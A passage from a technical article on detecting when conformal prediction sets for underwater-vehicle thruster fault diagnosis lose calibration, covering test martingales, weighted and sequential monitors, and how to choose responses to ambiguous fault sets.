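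The vehicle's response to a prediction set also changes its later readings. Huang and colleagues tested this kind of feedback on a simulated highway, where a car switched to a cautious controller when its predicted risk plus the threshold became too high. At speeds of up to 40 metres per second, above the 30 used in training, a car using only the fast controller lasted an average of 19.4 seconds of a 40-second run before crashing. With switching, the car lasted an average of 37.8 seconds, but its average speed fell from 35.1 to 23.9 metres per second.

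Their guarantee requires the system to be "eventually safe", meaning that if the threshold stays high for long enough, the resulting behaviour must bring the miss rate below α. Slowing down makes driving easier to predict but may not make thruster faults easier to identify. In tests by Yin and colleagues, even a small change of speed made a thruster classifier much less accurate. If a thruster monitor slows the vehicle to a speed missing from the calibration data, misses may increase, and the threshold could keep rising until every prediction set contains every label. Engineers can reduce this risk by calibrating at the speed the vehicle will use when its predictions are uncertain.

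## Detecting failed calibration and choosing a safe response

Updating a threshold during a mission takes a steady supply of labels. A vehicle with fewer labels may still be able to detect that its stored threshold no longer works, and then treat its prediction sets with more caution.

### Three different changes

| Question | What the software checks | Needs fault labels? |
|---|---|---|
| Have the inputs changed? | The sensor readings, for example their distance from the training data | No |
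| Have the true-label scores changed? | The score of the true fault in each reading | Yes |
| Has coverage fallen below target? | How often the prediction sets miss the true fault | Yes |

A change in scores doesn't necessarily mean that the prediction sets miss the true fault. For example, if the true fault's score rises from 0.2 to 0.4 and the threshold is 0.72, the sets still contain it.

Input changes are the easiest to detect. Isaku, Sartaj and Ali (2025), in *Digital Twin-Based Out-of-Distribution Detection in Autonomous Vessels*, tested a detector on five simulated vessels, including two underwater vehicles, the Remus 100 and the NPS AUV. One neural network predicts the vessel's motion over the next 60 seconds, and a second checks whether that motion resembles normal operation. On several vessels, the detector's chance of scoring an unusual state as more abnormal than a normal one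 reached 99%. But the unusual states came from sensor noise, shifted rudder angles and sudden currents, so an alarm could mean either a fault or a change in the water.

Unusual inputs may also be harmless. Lin and colleagues simulated a cart balancing a pole while varying gravity and the pole's length and mass. Many settings produced motion very unlike the training data, yet the controller kept the pole up. In Lee's pandemic sales records, input detectors raised an alarm on every task, including the one that lost no coverage.

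### Betting against exchangeability

A conformal test martingale is a running number, called wealth, that tends to stay low while readings are exchangeable and can grow quickly when they are not. Vovk (2019), in *Testing randomness*, describes the method:

1. Score the new reading. A score computed from the inputs alone addresses the first question in the table, and the true label's score addresses the second.
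2. Compare it with all n scores so far, including itself. The p-value is p = (number of higher scores + u × number of equal scores) / n, where u is a random number between 0 and 1.
3. Multiply the wealth, which starts at 1, by f(p). The betting function f is never negative and averages 1 when p is uniform between 0 and 1.
4. Raise an alarm when the wealth reaches 1/δ.

If two of the first 59 scores are higher than the 60th, none equals it, and u = 0.4, then p = 2.4/60 = 0.04.

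If the readings are exchangeable, the newest score is equally likely to hold any rank, and its rank does not depend on the order of the earlier scores. The p-values are therefore uniform and independent, and no bet makes the wealth grow on average. If the software stopped betting at the first alarm, its average wealth would still be at most 1, and its wealth would be at least 1/δ whenever an alarm had occurred. The probability of ever raising a false alarm is therefore at most δ, a result known as Ville's inequality.

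One possible bet is f(p) = 0.5/√p. A p-value of 0.04 multiplies the wealth by 0.5/0.2 = 2.5. Five such readings in a row bring it to 98 and a sixth to 244, which passes the alarm limit of 100 for δ = 0.01. A p-value of 0.25 leaves the wealth unchanged, and a p-value of 1 halves it. The bet belongs to the family θp^(θ−1), with θ between 0 and 1. (Vovk's paper prints the exponent with the wrong sign.)

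Vovk applied a more elaborate bet to 9,298 handwritten digits from the US Postal Service. The final wealth was 4.71 × 10¹⁸ with the digits in their original order and 0.0142 after a random shuffle. The alarm therefore came entirely from the order of the data, which does not affect a comparison of the digits as one unordered batch.

### Changes at launch and late in the mission

The martingales rank each score only against earlier ones, so if a shift is present from the first reading, there are no scores from before the shift to compare against. Podkopaev and Ramdas (2021), in *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*, simulated such a shift. It reduced accuracy by more than 10 percentage points, but the martingales did not grow. Starting with 100 readings from the old conditions helped, though most runs still missed the shift.

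If a vehicle was calibrated in a tank, the shift may well be present from launch. Engineers should therefore put the tank's calibration scores at the start of the sequence and begin betting with the first sea reading.

Later changes take longer to detect because the wealth shrinks while readings remain exchangeable. With the bet 0.5/√p, each exchangeable reading typically multiplies the wealth by about 0.82, leaving around 4 × 10⁻⁹ after 100 readings. If every later p-value were 0.04, an alarm would then take 27 readings, compared with six if the change had come at the start. After 1,000 exchangeable readings, it would take 216.

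Bhattacharyya and Ramdas (2026), in *Optimal distribution-free sequential change detection with conformal martingales*, prove that this delay can grow in proportion to the time before the change. They fix this by starting a new bet at every reading. The bet started at reading k gets a weight w_k, the weights sum to at most 1, and the alarm sounds when the weighted total wealth reaches 1/δ. The probability of ever raising a false alarm is still at most δ. With w_k = 1/(k(k+1)), the delays of 27 and 216 readings fall to at most 16 and 21.

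A team can also allow occasional false alarms and limit how often they occur. In the versions Vovk describes, the average time between false alarms is at least c readings. At one reading per second and c = 10,000, false alarms could occur every 2.8 hours on average, so a vehicle on a day-long mission would need a response that takes little time and energy.

### Alarms from correlated readings

Suppose a passing wave raises the scores for six seconds, and the vehicle takes one reading per second. If each of the six p-values is 0.04, the wealth rises by a factor of 244, enough to trigger an alarm near launch or in a version of the test that restarts its bets. If the readings were independent, the probability of six p-values in a row at or below 0.04 would be about 4 in a billion. But one wave can produce all six. The calibration data may have contained just as many waves, in which case coverage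 over the whole mission would still be 90%.

Readings that resemble their neighbours are not exchangeable, so the alarm is technically correct, but it isn't evidence that the threshold is out of date. Bhattacharyya and Ramdas assume independent readings, so their method has the same weakness.

Engineers can reduce these alarms by betting on one reading per minute, if a minute is long enough for the waves' effect to fade. Collecting six suspicious readings would then take six minutes instead of six seconds. A tide lasts for hours, so it would still produce long runs of similar scores.

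### Weighted martingales and harmless shifts

*WATCH* (Prinster, Han and colleagues, 2025) runs two martingales side by side in order to ignore shifts that the prediction sets can adapt to. The first uses only the inputs. When it detects a change, the software starts weighting the calibration scores by their inputs, as in weighted conformal prediction. The second uses the true labels to test whether these weighted scores fit the new readings.

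| Input martingale | Weighted martingale | Diagnosis |
|---|---|---|
| Alarm | No alarm | Covariate shift that the weights correct |
| Alarm | Alarm | Covariate shift too severe to correct |
| No alarm | Alarm | The probability of each label given the input has changed |

In a test on US medical spending records, the shift began after the 500th of 3,000 readings, but coverage stayed at or above its 90% target. An ordinary martingale still raised an alarm, while the weighted one didn't, and its prediction intervals became narrower. On photographs with altered brightness, the weighted martingale did not raise an alarm for mild changes but did at the most severe level.

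Part of this advantage may come from the choice of bet. The ordinary martingale bet on both high and low p-values, so it could raise an alarm when predictions improved. The bet 0.5/√p loses wealth when scores fall, so it probably would not have raised an alarm over the improvement in the medical data, even without weighting.

The diagnosis could also be wrong for a thruster. In the earlier example of a steady current, both martingales could raise an alarm, which the table lists as a sign of severe covariate shift. Collecting more tank readings with the same shortfall in thrust would not help, because the relation between shortfalls and faults has changed.

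The weighted method also requires that, given the collection of earlier readings, the new reading not depend on their order. Prinster and colleagues omitted this condition from early versions of the paper and later added it. Their covariate-shift test meets the condition because it assumes independent readings, but each reading from a vehicle usually depends most on the ones just before it.

### Testing whether coverage has fallen

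Podkopaev and Ramdas test the third question directly. Their method can track any bounded measure of error, including the rate at which prediction sets miss the true label:

1. Use labelled data from the old conditions to compute an upper limit U on the miss rate there.
2. Choose a tolerance ε, such as 5 percentage points.
3. After each labelled reading in deployment, compute a lower limit L on the average miss rate so far. L must be valid at every moment at once, so that repeated checking doesn't add false alarms.
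4. Raise an alarm when L exceeds U + ε.

A false alarm can happen only if at least one of the two limits is wrong. If each is wrong with probability at most 5%, the chance of ever raising a false alarm is at most 10%. This holds however the conditions drift, as long as the readings are independent.

Suppose the sets missed 10% of 1,000 tank readings. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound for averages, gives an upper bound U of 13.9% on the tank miss rate, so L, the lower bound on the miss rate at sea, must exceed 18.9%. By the same inequality, this requires about 34 labelled readings if the sets miss 40% at sea, and about 400 if they miss 25%. Checking after every reading requires somewhat more readings. At one test manoeuvre every ten minutes, collecting 34 labels would take almost six hours and collecting 400 almost three days, and most of the labels would be "no fault".

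Podkopaev and Ramdas added three levels of fog to photographs and tested prediction sets with 90% target coverage and a tolerance of 5 percentage points. Only the thickest fog consistently triggered an alarm. In a separate test on handwritten digits, moving the digit within the image reduced accuracy the most, although it is arguably the change that bothers people least. Engineers may therefore misjudge how much a change affects a classifier if they go by how bad it looks.

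A miss rate averaged since launch rises slowly when failures begin late. If the miss rate is 10% for the first 1,000 labelled readings and then rises to 40%, the average takes another 420 readings to reach 18.9%. Starting a new test at each reading avoids this delay but causes repeated false alarms. *Sequential change detection via backward confidence sequences* (2023) also considers harmful shifts, and the expected delay of its method is shorter when the error increases more.

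Martingales can raise an alarm sooner than Podkopaev and Ramdas's sequential test. Prinster and colleagues compared the two methods on three datasets, with a 1% false-alarm probability. On the medical data, the average delay was about 115 readings for martingales and between 475 and 537 for the sequential test. The other two datasets showed a similar gap. When both methods instead controlled the average time between false alarms, the martingales' advantage was much smaller, and disappeared on the bicycle-hire data. These results look more favourable to martingales than Podkopaev and Ramdas's simulations, probably in part because the martingales had more readings from the old conditions to compare with. For a safety decision, the slower sequential test has the advantage that its alarm refers to missed faults.

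*Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (Zhang, Cai and colleagues, 2026) reduces the number of labels needed to estimate the miss rate by adding guesses from a second model. Suppose the guesses imply a 12% miss rate on 5,000 unlabelled readings. On 100 labelled readings from the same conditions, they imply a 14% miss rate, but the true rate is 30%. The guesses are 16 points too low on the labelled readings, so adding 16 points to the 12% gives a corrected estimate of 28%. This correction works on average however poor the guesses are, though poor guesses save few labels.

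The thruster classifier's own top label would be useless as a guess at the true fault. With the simple score, every non-empty prediction set contains that label, so checking the sets against it would reveal almost no misses. A separate diagnosis based on forces and motion might work better.

### Choosing a response to an ambiguous set

Suppose the prediction set is {nominal, front-left thruster at 60–70%}. The vehicle should reduce the power of the paired thruster if the front-left one is weak, but doing so wastes thrust if the front-left one is healthy. The true condition could also be a fault outside the set, such as fishing line winding round a rear thruster.

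The table gives invented losses in minutes of mission time, with the risk of losing the vehicle converted into minutes. Before a calibration alarm, the assumed probabilities of the three conditions are 75%, 20% and 5%. After an alarm, they are 50%, 10% and 40%.

| Response | No fault | Front-left at 60–70% | Fault outside the set | Average before alarm | Average after alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
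| Wait ten minutes | 0 | 10 | 300 | 17 | 121 |
| Reduce the paired thruster | 15 | 2 | 300 | 27 | 128 |
| Slow down | 10 | 5 | 120 | 15 | 54 |
| Pulse each thruster | 4 | 6 | 120 | 10 | 51 |
| Ask an operator | 25 | 25 | 60 | 27 | 39 |
| Surface | 60 | 60 | 80 | 61 | 68 |

Sending test pulses has the lowest expected loss before the alarm. After the alarm, asking an operator is better because a pulse could wind the line tighter. The switch happens once the probability of a fault outside the set passes about 26%. If the vehicle has no link to an operator, test pulses remain the best choice until that probability reaches about 58%, after which surfacing is better. Surfacing may not be possible under ice or a ship's hull, or if the fault affects the vertical thrusters.

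If the software considers only the two labels in the set, waiting has the lowest average loss, at 2 minutes compared with 4 for the pulses. But this holds only while the probability of a fault outside the set is below about 1.3%, and a 90% coverage target doesn't justify assuming a probability that low.

Waiting may also provide little new information, since the same current or weed can affect consecutive readings. Some faults, such as the overload in MBARI's tests, leave only seconds to react. A rule that allows waiting should therefore set a time limit and specify the response when it expires.

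The prediction set does not supply the probabilities in this calculation. Engineers could estimate them from earlier cases with similar sets, but a calibration alarm makes those cases less relevant. A team that can't justify any probabilities could choose the response with the smallest worst-case loss. That response is the pulses (6 minutes) if the true condition must be in the set, and the operator (60 minutes) if it may be outside.

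### "Cannot isolate" as a separate state

If the software records an ambiguous set as "nominal", as the BlueROV2 rule did with rejected diagnoses, it in effect always chooses the first row of the table. A separate "cannot isolate" state lets the software start a timer, run a test or call for help.

In *World Model Failure Classification and Anomaly Detection for Autonomous Inspection*, Ho, Ginting and colleagues (2026) use a similar separation for a walking robot that reads gauges. They set one conformal threshold from successful inspections and another from known failures. A video that fits only the first group counts as a success, one that fits only the second as a known failure, and one that fits neither as an anomaly. The method was over 90% accurate on videos from an office and an industrial site. Its rule gives no label to a video that fits both groups. Such a video corresponds to a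 set containing both "nominal" and a fault.

A thruster monitor would need at least these states:

- **Nominal:** the set contains only "no fault".
- **Fault isolated:** every label in the set calls for the same corrective action.
- **Cannot isolate:** the set is empty, or its labels call for different actions.
- **Calibration suspect:** a monitor has raised an alarm, so even a single-label set needs confirmation.

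If a crew resets the "no fault" threshold after a mission using readings that the software recorded as nominal, any unresolved faults among them will enter the calibration data as healthy readings. Their high scores would raise the threshold, and "no fault" would then appear in more of the prediction sets for real faults.
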